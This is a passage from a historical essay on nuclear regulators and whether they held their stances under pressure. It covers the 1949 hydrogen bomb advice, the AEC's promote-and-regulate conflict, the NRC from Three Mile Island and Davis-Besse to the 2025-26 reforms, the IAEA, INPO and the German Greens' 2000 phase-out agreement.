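After the Soviet test, some American scientists urged a crash programme to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. An ordinary atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and designers can keep adding more, so the explosion has no natural upper limit. The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists that Oppenheimer chaired, for advice.

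Eight members of the General Advisory Committee met in Washington on 29 and 30 October 1949 to consider the hydrogen bomb. In their report to Lilienthal (General Advisory Committee, 1949), they estimated that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and that it would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs. None of them supported such an effort. Six, including Oppenheimer, wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced" because using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it.

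In the same report, the eight recommended more work on battlefield bombs and studies of how to produce more fissionable material, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. The six conceded that the Soviet Union might build the weapon, but argued that an American programme would not deter it from doing so, and that the United States could answer an attack about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

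The committee's members took this stance only when they faced a real decision. Oppenheimer had supported work on the Super, despite some doubts, from early 1947 until September 1949, and Fermi had urged it until that October. They then kept to their new stance, and when the committee met again in early December, no member wanted to change the advice.

The commissioners split three to two. *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, the memorandum Lilienthal (1949) sent to Truman in November, records that he, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against development. Lilienthal believed the weapon would add nothing to the country's strength and would persuade much of the world that the United States was resigned to war. Smyth pointed out that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

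Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about controls on weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean argued that publicly renouncing the bomb would offer the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, alarm friends in Western Europe and have no good effect in Moscow. Both sides wanted another attempt at international control, but they disagreed about whether the United States should hold back on the bomb during that attempt.

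Congress was also pressing for an immediate programme at the highest priority. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which the 1946 Act had set up to oversee the Commission, had toured the laboratories at Berkeley and Los Alamos and were enthusiastic about the idea. McMahon, whose bill had put civilians in charge, planned to convene the full committee within weeks.

On 31 January 1950, Truman told Lilienthal that he had directed the Commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was feasible (Truman, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950). The Commission and the Department of Defense would jointly set the scale and pace of the work, so the civilian Commission no longer decided even these alone. Truman publicly described the order as continuing existing work until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman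 Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950).

A study of the weapon's feasibility required building one and setting it off, as the General Advisory Committee had said in October. Truman's advisers asked whether such a programme would prejudge the larger choice, and *NSC 68*, the strategy paper he commissioned on the day he ordered the study, quotes their question.

Lilienthal left the Commission on 15 February 1950. The museum's profile calls this a retirement, so it does not prove that he resigned in protest. But the Commission's leadership did change. Dean was chairman by the time Foster, the acting defence secretary, pressed for a larger effort in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. Strauss later succeeded Dean.

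In 1954 the Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance, which ended his role as a government adviser. In the part of the hearing printed in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, the questioner asked whether the committee's words had opposed only a crash programme, and Oppenheimer answered that they had opposed the programme itself. The hearing also covered his loyalty and associations, so the outcome cannot be attributed to his advice on the bomb alone. Still, other scientists could see that the government had used an adviser's candid opinion as evidence against him.

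The advisers and most of the commissioners stated a limit and held to it under pressure, but the President, who had every right to decide, overruled them and chose the larger weapon. Afterwards, people who disagreed with them ran the Commission. Civilian control in the legal sense had worked as the campaigners of 1945 wanted, since a civilian President made the decision on the advice of civilians.

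The six advisers had written that it was by no means certain the Soviet Union would produce a hydrogen bomb within a decade, but it exploded its first hydrogen device within four years. Nobody knows whether it would have done so if the United States had held back. A quarter of a century later, Herbert York, who had run a weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct.

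### Promoter and regulator

In 1954 Congress ended the government's monopoly and asked the Commission to bring private companies into nuclear power. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, lists three jobs the new Act gave the Commission: making weapons, encouraging a civilian industry, and protecting the public from its hazards. The last two form a dual mandate, in which one body must both promote a technology and restrain it.

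The United States had no urgent need for the electricity. Walker attributes the rush to build nuclear power stations mainly to fear of falling behind Britain and, worse, the Soviet Union. Fear of a rival had also started the bomb programme. In 1953 Commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" and said energy-poor countries would drift towards Moscow if the Soviets won. Officials also wanted to show that atomic energy had a constructive side.

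Utilities were interested but wary, because early nuclear plants would cost more than coal and nobody could rule out an accident. The Commission offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidize further work and waive its fuel-use charges for seven years. It also wanted its safety rules light enough not to frighten them away. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great hazard was that this benefit to mankind would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

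Libby and his colleagues had a serious defence. They knew that a bad accident could destroy the young industry, so they regarded safety as a condition of growth. The rules their staff drafted reflected the best scientific information of the time, and the Commission never promised that accidents would not happen. Walker concludes that officials thought promotion more immediate than safety, but not more important. He was the historian of the agency that inherited the Commission's regulators, so he may have had some reason to be kind, but his account of what happened next is critical.

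In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Lagoona Beach on Lake Erie. The site was within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers understood fast breeders much less well than ordinary water-cooled reactors. The Commission's outside expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported privately that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public.

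That June a congressman taunted Strauss by claiming the companies never meant to build anything. Strauss replied that they had already spent eight million dollars and would break ground on 8 August, and that he would attend the ceremony. His agency had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. Murray then disclosed the safety committee's doubts to Congress. When the governor of Michigan asked for a copy of the committee's report, the Commission refused, saying it was an internal document.

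The commissioners approved the permit on 2 August by three votes to one, with Murray against. Their rule required "reasonable assurance" that a plant could operate at its site without undue risk to the public. Harold Vance, who voted with the majority, admitted that they did not yet have that assurance. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," he said, explaining that waiting might delay a very important programme.

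His answer to the charge of recklessness was that the permit was conditional. The companies could not load fuel until they had settled the open questions and obtained a second licence, and Vance thought their chances of doing so were very good. The weakness of this arrangement is that a regulator finds it harder to refuse a licence once the plant has been built.

This case clearly meets the test for drift. The commissioners kept the rule but set it aside for a project they wanted, citing the timetable rather than the danger. The dam managers who classified an awkward reading as provisional did much the same. In October 1966, after the reactor had started up, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Because the reactor failed but nobody was hurt, the accident did not settle who had been right in 1956.

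### An overseer in a hurry

The Joint Committee might have been the outside check the Commission needed. It had nine members from each house of Congress, the Commission had to keep it fully informed, and Congress usually passed whatever it recommended. Its members were furious about the Detroit permit, and its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, accused the Commission of holding secret proceedings and began reforming the Commission's procedures.

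But the committee's Democratic majority also thought that the Commission was moving too slowly. In the same year, two of its members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, sponsored a bill that would have ordered the Commission to build six pilot reactors of different designs to advance the technology "at the maximum possible rate". Congress narrowly defeated it. Strauss and his colleagues wanted private industry to build the reactors, and each new private project helped them fend off such a bill. The committee had therefore helped create the pressure behind the Detroit permit that it attacked.

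Anderson had his staff study whether to split regulation from promotion. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had made the same argument about an international authority. Anderson settled for smaller reforms that gave the safety committee a basis in law, made its reports on licensing cases public and required a public hearing on every reactor application.

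The Commission opposed all three but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted. Under the bill, the government would insure reactor owners for up to $500 million beyond the $60 million that private insurers would cover. A General Electric executive had told the committee that without such a law his company would stop work on a plant already under construction. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in August 1957.

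Several of the explanations for why power changes institutions apply here, to different degrees. In Bernstein's life cycle, a regulator is energetic when young, but the Commission was lenient in its first cases. The insurance law partly fits Stigler's theory that an industry acquires its own regulator, because the companies obtained something from the state that they could not buy elsewhere. But the companies were reluctant, and officials had to coax them. Michels's link between growth and caution fits poorly, since the Commission had about 7,200 employees in 1969, hardly more than in 1952. Selznick's account of an agency that accommodates allies whose support it needs fits best. The Commission needed private builders to prove that its approach worked, and it accommodated them privately by withholding the safety committee's report.

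### The loss of trust

Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. The Commission's regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent, so each employee had more than four times as much to handle. The new plants were also far larger than any that engineers had experience running. Companies complained that reviews took too long, and one executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

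In the autumn of 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at a laboratory funded by the Commission, attacked the Commission's radiation limits. They calculated that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, it would cause 17,000 extra cancer cases a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. Gofman called the policy "legalized murder".

The Commission replied that Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from high doses to very low ones, and that the whole population could not receive a dose calculated for someone standing at a plant's fence all year. Most specialists in radiation protection agreed that the real risk was far smaller. In 1968 most plants had released less than 3 per cent of the radioactivity permitted in liquids and less than 1 per cent of that permitted in gases. If harm is proportional to dose, a population receiving 1 per cent of the limit would suffer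 320 extra cases by Gofman and Tamplin's higher estimate. Their critics still had to explain why the limit was so much looser than it needed to be.

In June 1971 the Commission proposed to cut the permitted radioactive releases from nuclear plants about a hundredfold. It had tightened its radiation standards once before, after the controversy over fallout from bomb tests. The Commission made the 1971 proposal over the industry's protests, which shows that it had not become purely a promoter of nuclear power. Its motives were mixed, however. Officials also wanted to reassure the public and undercut their critics, and the cut required little change because most plants were already far below the old limits.

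The dispute over emergency cooling did more damage. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so the core can melt if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes. The Commission had relied on the containment building, the shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity. In October 1967 a task force it had appointed acknowledged that a melting core could breach the containment if the emergency cooling failed. Public safety then depended on the emergency cooling systems, and engineers had very little experimental evidence of how they would perform.

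The Commission planned to get that evidence from a test reactor in Idaho, but it moved money from this project and other safety research into the breeder reactor, despite complaints from its regulatory staff and its safety committee. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary experiments on a simulated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real one. They let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core.

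Commission officials tried to keep the results from the public, and even withheld information from the Joint Committee. At the time they were asking President Nixon to back the breeder reactor, and utilities were demanding faster licences. In June 1971 they published interim standards for emergency cooling, which in some cases would force utilities to run their plants at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier to protest against the misuse of technology, called the standards vague and meaningless, and some scientists in the Commission's own laboratories shared its doubts.

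The regulatory staff answered that the model differed from a real reactor in size, design and the path the water took, that their decisions included large safety margins, and that they expected to resolve the problem soon. They had a case on the engineering but not on candour, since the Commission had given its critics good reason to think that it would hide bad news to protect the programme. Public hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973, taking up 135 days and producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim standards.

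The federal appeals court in Washington had also intervened by then, ruling in July 1971 that the Commission had made "a mockery" of a new law requiring agencies to consider the environmental effects of their actions. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, and his colleagues decided not to appeal. In October he told an industry audience that the Commission had been right to protect nuclear power in its infancy, but would now act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's battles. The change came from an outside court and a new chairman, much as Voss and Sherman had found in the unions that recovered their purpose.

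### The split of 1974

Schlesinger's speech could not change the statute, and critics, who wanted reform to restrain nuclear power, compared the Commission to a fox guarding a henhouse. The decisive push for reform came after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when Nixon wanted a separate agency that could concentrate on licensing reactors, and presumably license them faster. The reform therefore reached Congress partly as a way to speed up nuclear power.

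The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) sets out the case for splitting the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The committee cited growing criticism of the conflict between regulating an industry and developing its technology. It also cited an internal AEC study that had found the protection of bomb-grade material in private hands "entirely inadequate" to prevent theft. One reason, according to the study, was that the AEC's regulators gave this work a lower priority than reactor safety.

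The senators also had to answer the old argument that a controller must build the technology to understand it. They found that the combined agency had not given its regulators that understanding. The 54 people who managed safety research worked on the Commission's development side, and contractors did the research, mostly in the Commission's own facilities. The committee accepted that regulators need first-hand knowledge, but not that they must also build the technology. Its remedy was to give the new regulator its own research office, access to the government's laboratories, and no promotional duties.

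President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the two agencies that replaced the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the weapons, the laboratories and reactor development, along with research on other sources of energy. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) lists about $4.2 billion and 7,124 employees for it in fiscal year 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission got about $140 million and 1,900 employees. Its core staff came from the AEC's regulatory division, which meant that many of the same people continued to judge the same reactors.

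## Did separate nuclear watchdogs stay strict?

The regulators who moved to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in January 1975 no longer answered to anyone with a reactor programme to protect. Walker describes the new agency as the final arbiter on safety and thinks the demands of development were less likely to override its judgement. The industry, Congress and the President could still press it to relent.

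Two other nuclear watchdogs have much weaker powers than the NRC, which can fine a company, revoke its licence or order its reactor to shut down. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, can enter a country only with that country's agreement. If a government cheats, the agency's strongest step is to report it to the United Nations Security Council. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that American utilities founded in 1979, has no legal powers, but it can give a plant a bad grade and tell the owner's peers and insurer.

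### Three Mile Island

Two months after the NRC opened, a technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. In its timeline, the NRC credits the fire with prompting a series of new rules.

That October the agency published a study, begun under its predecessor, that rated the risks of nuclear power as very small compared with those of fires, dam failures and air crashes. Critics inside and outside the agency objected that the data did not support the conclusions in the study's summary. In January 1979 the commissioners withdrew their full endorsement of the summary. No disaster had forced the retraction, and it weakened a claim that helped the industry.

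On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held. By one estimate, 14 or 15 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped. Regulators had spent a decade arguing about accidents caused by large pipe breaks, but this one began with a small fault that the operators made worse. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together.

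After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences while it worked out what to change. It set new requirements for operator training and limits on operators' overtime, stationed at least two inspectors at every site, and set up an office to study operating data from all plants. It allowed low-power testing again in February 1980 and issued a full-power licence that August. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until 1985.

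A burst of strict regulation after a disaster fits Bernstein's life cycle of regulators, but it also fits an agency learning from the accident. The new rules addressed faults the accident had exposed, so they were a revision based on evidence.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around some of the nozzles, the tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could break off and let the cooling water out. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required shutting the reactor down, and FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed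 with the company on a shutdown date of 16 February.

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes how the company found three cracked nozzles and then a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked out and eaten through the lid's six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water, and it was bulging slightly and showing signs of cracking. The cavity had probably been growing for several years.

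In December 2002 the NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, who investigates the agency from within, concluded that a wish to save the company money had largely driven the delay. He also thought the agency had informally begun to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although its own standard required only a lack of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe.

In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, Meserve (2003) replied as NRC chairman that four of Bell's five findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The NRC's experts had agreed unanimously that the nozzles posed no significant danger before 16 February, and the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. Nobody at the agency knew about the cavity when it agreed to the delay, so Meserve regarded criticism based on the cavity as hindsight. He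 conceded only that staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the company's extra precautions.

GAO was less sure that the experts' confidence was justified. The NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, so its staff used the guidance for amending licences. They did not give a written rationale for more than a year. GAO's consultants said the staff's estimate of the risk was too low, and even that estimate was above the level the NRC generally accepts.

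The delay lasted only seven weeks, but the cavity had probably taken years to form, so the worse failure came earlier. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, the company showed the NRC's resident inspector rust and boric acid on the lid. Acid deposits had also clogged the plant's air monitors. The inspectors did not recognise what these signs meant, and the agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer, which led to fewer inspections. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, noted that a senior NRC official's memorandum now referred to "an institutional failure" in 2000.

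Davis-Besse is a weaker case of drift than the breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach. In 1956 the commissioners set aside their safety experts' doubts to keep a favoured project on schedule, whereas in 2001 the experts agreed to the delay and the NRC had no project of its own to protect. But the NRC had made reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" one of its goals. After the discovery of the cavity, it also rejected GAO's advice to write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, saying it had enough. That refusal counts against the agency more than the delay, because by then it knew how poorly the existing guidance had worked.

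The NRC seldom used its strongest powers. In the 28 years to 2004, it ordered only one operating plant to shut down, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep on duty. In fiscal year 2003 it proposed fines totalling $120,000 against two power companies for giving it incomplete or inaccurate information. Its defenders could answer that a company expecting an order will usually shut its plant down first, as FirstEnergy eventually did, so a count of orders understates the agency's influence.

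### The charge of strangling the industry

Other critics thought that the NRC had become far too strict. President Trump made their case in an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2025). He pointed out that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but that only two of the few authorised since had entered commercial operation. He accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the drawbacks of doing without nuclear power.

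These numbers do not prove that the regulator caused the collapse. Utilities stopped ordering new plants after 1978 and cancelled many that they had already planned. In the nine years after August 1980, the NRC gave full-power licences to more than forty reactors, most of which had construction permits from the mid-1970s. It could not license plants that utilities did not want to build, though its critics can reply that the expense of meeting its rules was one reason utilities did not want to build them.

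The two completed reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, show how hard it is to apportion the blame. Southern Nuclear applied to build them in March 2008, and they entered service in July 2023 and April 2024. The NRC issued the licences early in 2012, so construction took most of the fifteen years. The review still took four years, which is long for a company that must pay for it by the hour.

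In fiscal year 2004, the NRC collected about $546 million of its $626 million budget from the companies it regulates. A follower of Stigler might expect such an agency to go easy on the firms that fund it, while Trump argued that hourly billing rewards slow reviews. Neither inference is convincing without evidence that the fees affected particular decisions.

### A stance rewritten from above

Congress had already acted on a milder version of the complaint. The bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, told the NRC to regulate efficiently, not to "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society, and to adopt a new mission statement. World Nuclear News's *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* quotes both versions. In the old one, the NRC licensed and regulated nuclear materials "to provide reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public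 health and safety". In the new one, which the commissioners approved in January 2025, the agency protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

The new wording moves the agency partway back towards the dual mandate that Congress abolished in 1974. But Congress debated and passed the change openly, and a legislature may decide that its regulator has been too cautious.

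Trump's order went much further. It required the NRC to make a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months, cut staff, and complete a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, also within 18 months. Trump also complained that the NRC had failed at "efficiently promoting" nuclear energy, which had not been its job since 1975. That month a representative of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, told the agency's leaders that it should "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had tested, according to three people who knew of the meeting (Camacho and Behr 2025, *DOGE told regulator to 'rubber stamp' nuclear*). The NRC's chairman, David Wright, told senators that he would preserve the agency's independence.

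In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), by an e-mail that gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction", according to NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Hanson had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. ProPublica reports that no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. It also found records of an Idaho meeting where an official named Cohen, who later became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy, told those present to assume that the NRC would do "whatever we tell the NRC to do".

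Hanson said his dismissal was illegal. A year later, in a case about another agency, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a president may dismiss the heads of multimember commissions without cause. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent and removed most of the legal basis for Hanson's argument. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee energy* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that the dissenting justices named the NRC among the bodies likely to lose their independence.

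The agency also lost staff. ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals between January 2025 and February 2026. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows".

By March 2026 the NRC had listed 28 rules that it had finished or planned under the order. The one on radiation protection shows especially clearly whether the agency was responding to evidence. Trump had called both the linear no-threshold model and the standard built on it scientifically unsound. The model treats any dose of radiation, however small, as adding some risk of cancer. The standard requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limits.

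In July the NRC proposed to drop the standard but keep the model. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency considered setting a level below which radiation counts as safe, but found that the science did not support one. So the commissioners declined to endorse Trump's scientific claim, although he could dismiss them. They may also have wanted a rule that would survive in court, since the agency had reached the same conclusion about the model in a review that ended in 2021.

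The US regulators reaffirmed that small doses carry some risk, but still proposed loosening the rule that made operators reduce them. Ho Nieh, who had replaced Wright as chairman, said that the limits themselves would not change and that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, 2026). Mondaq's summary, however, lists higher thresholds for public doses and effluents among the proposals. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that people would absorb more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money" (The Daily Record, *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, 2026). The industry argues that reducing doses ever further costs more than it is worth. A government can reasonably make that judgement on financial grounds, but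 the agency had found no new evidence that the danger was smaller.

Some of the final rules were milder than the drafts. In November the NRC set strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, but according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), it dropped plans to restrict representation by people who aren't lawyers and to make objectors argue their full case before the agency agreed to hear it.

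The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose doubts about Lagoona Beach the old commission had tried to keep private, fared worse. Under a rule published on 17 November, the NRC would no longer have to send it applications to renew reactor licences, and the panel would lose its power to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Greg Halnon, the panel's chairman, welcomed the rule as consistent with its mission.

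These changes resemble what happened to the fictional dam board when its minister reversed its vote and replaced its members. They came from elected politicians, who decided that the NRC was too strict and had the power to act on that view, rather than from the NRC gaining a new position that changed its aims. The 1974 separation protected the regulator from the promoters inside its own agency, but much less from a president who wanted more reactors.

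### A promoter that also inspects

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in a December 1953 speech to the United Nations, which described both the horror of nuclear war and the "great boon" of peaceful atomic energy (quoted in Walker). The IAEA's Statute, in force since 1957, reflects both. The agency must spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military ends. On paper, this is the same dual mandate that worked so badly for the Atomic Energy Commission.

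The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections were weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, but in practice inspectors counted only the material that governments declared, at the sites they declared. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad in the 1980s and found nothing amiss, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The agency learned the scale of the effort only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors with much greater powers.

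The agency then became stricter. Its governing board confirmed that inspectors could demand to visit undeclared sites, and in 1993 the agency demanded access to two such sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and the agency reported it to the Security Council. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, under which a government supplies more information and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. The protocol binds only the governments that accept it, so the agency still depends on their consent.

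The International Atomic Energy Agency's hardest test of the next decade was pressure to find violations rather than overlook them. In March 2003 the United States, the largest contributor to the agency's budget, was about to invade Iraq on the ground that it had revived its weapons programmes. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme and that documents about uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. The invasion went ahead, and American investigators later found no revived programme either. The agency's findings in 2003 are evidence that it had not simply become eager to report violations. The United States tried to deny ElBaradei a third term in 2005 and failed.

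In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency declared Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in almost twenty years. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext and suspended cooperation, and inspectors left the country. The agency had kept its stance but lost much of the access it relied on as a result, and by the end of the year it could not verify what had become of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

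The IAEA's dual mandate probably did less harm than the American one because the agency had no reactor programme to defend, so a finding against Iraq or North Korea did not delay any project of its own. The governments on its board also had reason to fear each other's bombs, and even the United States and the Soviet Union agreed during the Cold War that other countries should not acquire them. The agency's promotional work may have helped its inspectors, since poorer countries accept inspections partly in return for technical help, which the board could withhold, as it did from Iran in 2007.

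Reactor safety is a useful contrast to weapons inspections, because the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have less to fear from one another over reactors and share an interest in reassuring the public. The agency's safety standards are mostly advisory, and critics have often accused it of playing down the harm done by the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. A dual mandate to promote and restrain a technology seems to matter less when someone powerful wants the restraining done properly.

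### Grades from one's peers

After Three Mile Island, the American utilities feared that another accident anywhere would ruin them all, and within the year they founded INPO. The political scientist Joseph Rees put this fear at the centre of his explanation of INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The public did not distinguish careful utilities from careless ones, so each company had a selfish reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

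INPO sends teams to each plant, including engineers on loan from other utilities, and grades what they find. It presents the results to the chief executives at a private meeting, where those whose plants did badly must face colleagues whose business they have put at risk. The grades also affect what the utilities' mutual insurer charges. Since the NRC requires operators to carry property insurance, a company could not easily leave INPO.

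INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to change. The reactors did not close until the NRC ordered them shut in 1987. INPO then blamed the company's top management and took its criticism to the board of directors, and senior executives left the following year. Peer pressure helped to remove the people responsible, but only after a regulator with legal powers had intervened. Rees considered the NRC's background presence part of the reason INPO worked.

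The rival argument works in reverse for utilities, because a utility that shares the blame for a careless neighbour has a reason to make that neighbour be more careful. American utilities in the 1980s mostly held local monopolies, which probably helped because they could share operating experience without losing customers to a competitor.

INPO's reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether its grades have become more generous. Companies speak frankly to its teams because the public will not see the results, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a campaign group that had requested them. INPO's teams did not catch the corrosion at Davis-Besse before 2002.

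The utilities still share an interest in a regulator the public believes. In February 2026 Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy held a private discussion of the threats to the NRC. One idea in the center's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* is that INPO and the industry's main trade association could publicly support a strong, independent regulator. If the NRC became unwilling to close a plant, INPO would lose the backing it needed at Peach Bottom.

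## Did the anti-nuclear movement hold its position in government?

West Germany's anti-nuclear movement wanted to close reactors, whereas the NRC, the IAEA and INPO all took for granted that reactors would run. In 1976 protesters began to gather at the site of the planned Brokdorf reactor on the Elbe. Glaser's *From Brokdorf to Fukushima* compares their clashes with police to a civil war. Others fought the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. In January 1980 people from these campaigns joined pacifists and other activists to found a national party, the Greens. In its first programme, the party demanded that the country immediately stop building and running nuclear plants.

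The Greens entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in 1983. Fallout from the Chernobyl disaster three years later brought the movement many new supporters, and no new German reactor came into service after 1989. In October 1998 the Greens, with less than 7 per cent of the vote, became the junior partner of the Social Democrats under Chancellor Gerhard Schröder. Jürgen Trittin, a Green, became the minister responsible for nuclear safety. His party had demanded that the reactors close at once, and it now had to say how soon that would be.

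### Thirty-two years

The utilities had threatened to claim compensation if the government closed their reactors by law, so Schröder's ministers negotiated. *Mehr Energie wagen* (Vogel and Weber, 2000) reports that a Green party conference in March 2000 let Trittin keep negotiating without an ultimatum. The two sides agreed on 14 June, and Blätter's *Ausstieg aus der Atomenergie?* (2000) reprints the text of the agreement.

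The agreement gave each reactor an allowance of electricity instead of a closing date, and the owner had to close the reactor once it had used up the allowance. To set the allowances, negotiators assumed a working life of 32 years and multiplied the years each reactor had left at the start of 2000 by an assumed yearly output. That output was 5.5 per cent above the average of the reactor's five best years in the 1990s. The 19 working reactors received 2,516 terawatt-hours in total, or about 15 more years at the assumed rate. RWE, one of the utilities, got a further 107 terawatt-hours for a reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich that a licensing dispute had kept shut, and could use them at other plants.

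The formula was generous to the owners. A reactor with 18 years left on paper would take 20 years to use up its allowance if it ran at 90 per cent of the assumed rate. Owners could also move allowances from older reactors to newer ones. The government promised not to disturb the plants' operation, single them out for new taxes, or try to change the safety standard. That last promise is surprising from a party that thought nobody could guarantee a reactor's safety. In return, the utilities accepted a time limit, agreed to stop sending spent fuel for reprocessing after June 2005, and gave up claims to compensation. They also acknowledged that the government would ban new reactors.

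Nine days later the Greens met in Münster to vote on the deal. Their ministers called it the best offer they could get and warned of a crisis with the Social Democrats, according to pecina.cz's *Greens face standoff over nuclear deal*. The delegates approved it with 64.4 per cent of the vote. In their resolution they complained that the deal fixed no final date and would close no reactor before the next election. They repeated that nuclear power was beyond anyone's control and promised to keep joining the protests at the nuclear waste storage sites in Gorleben and Ahaus.

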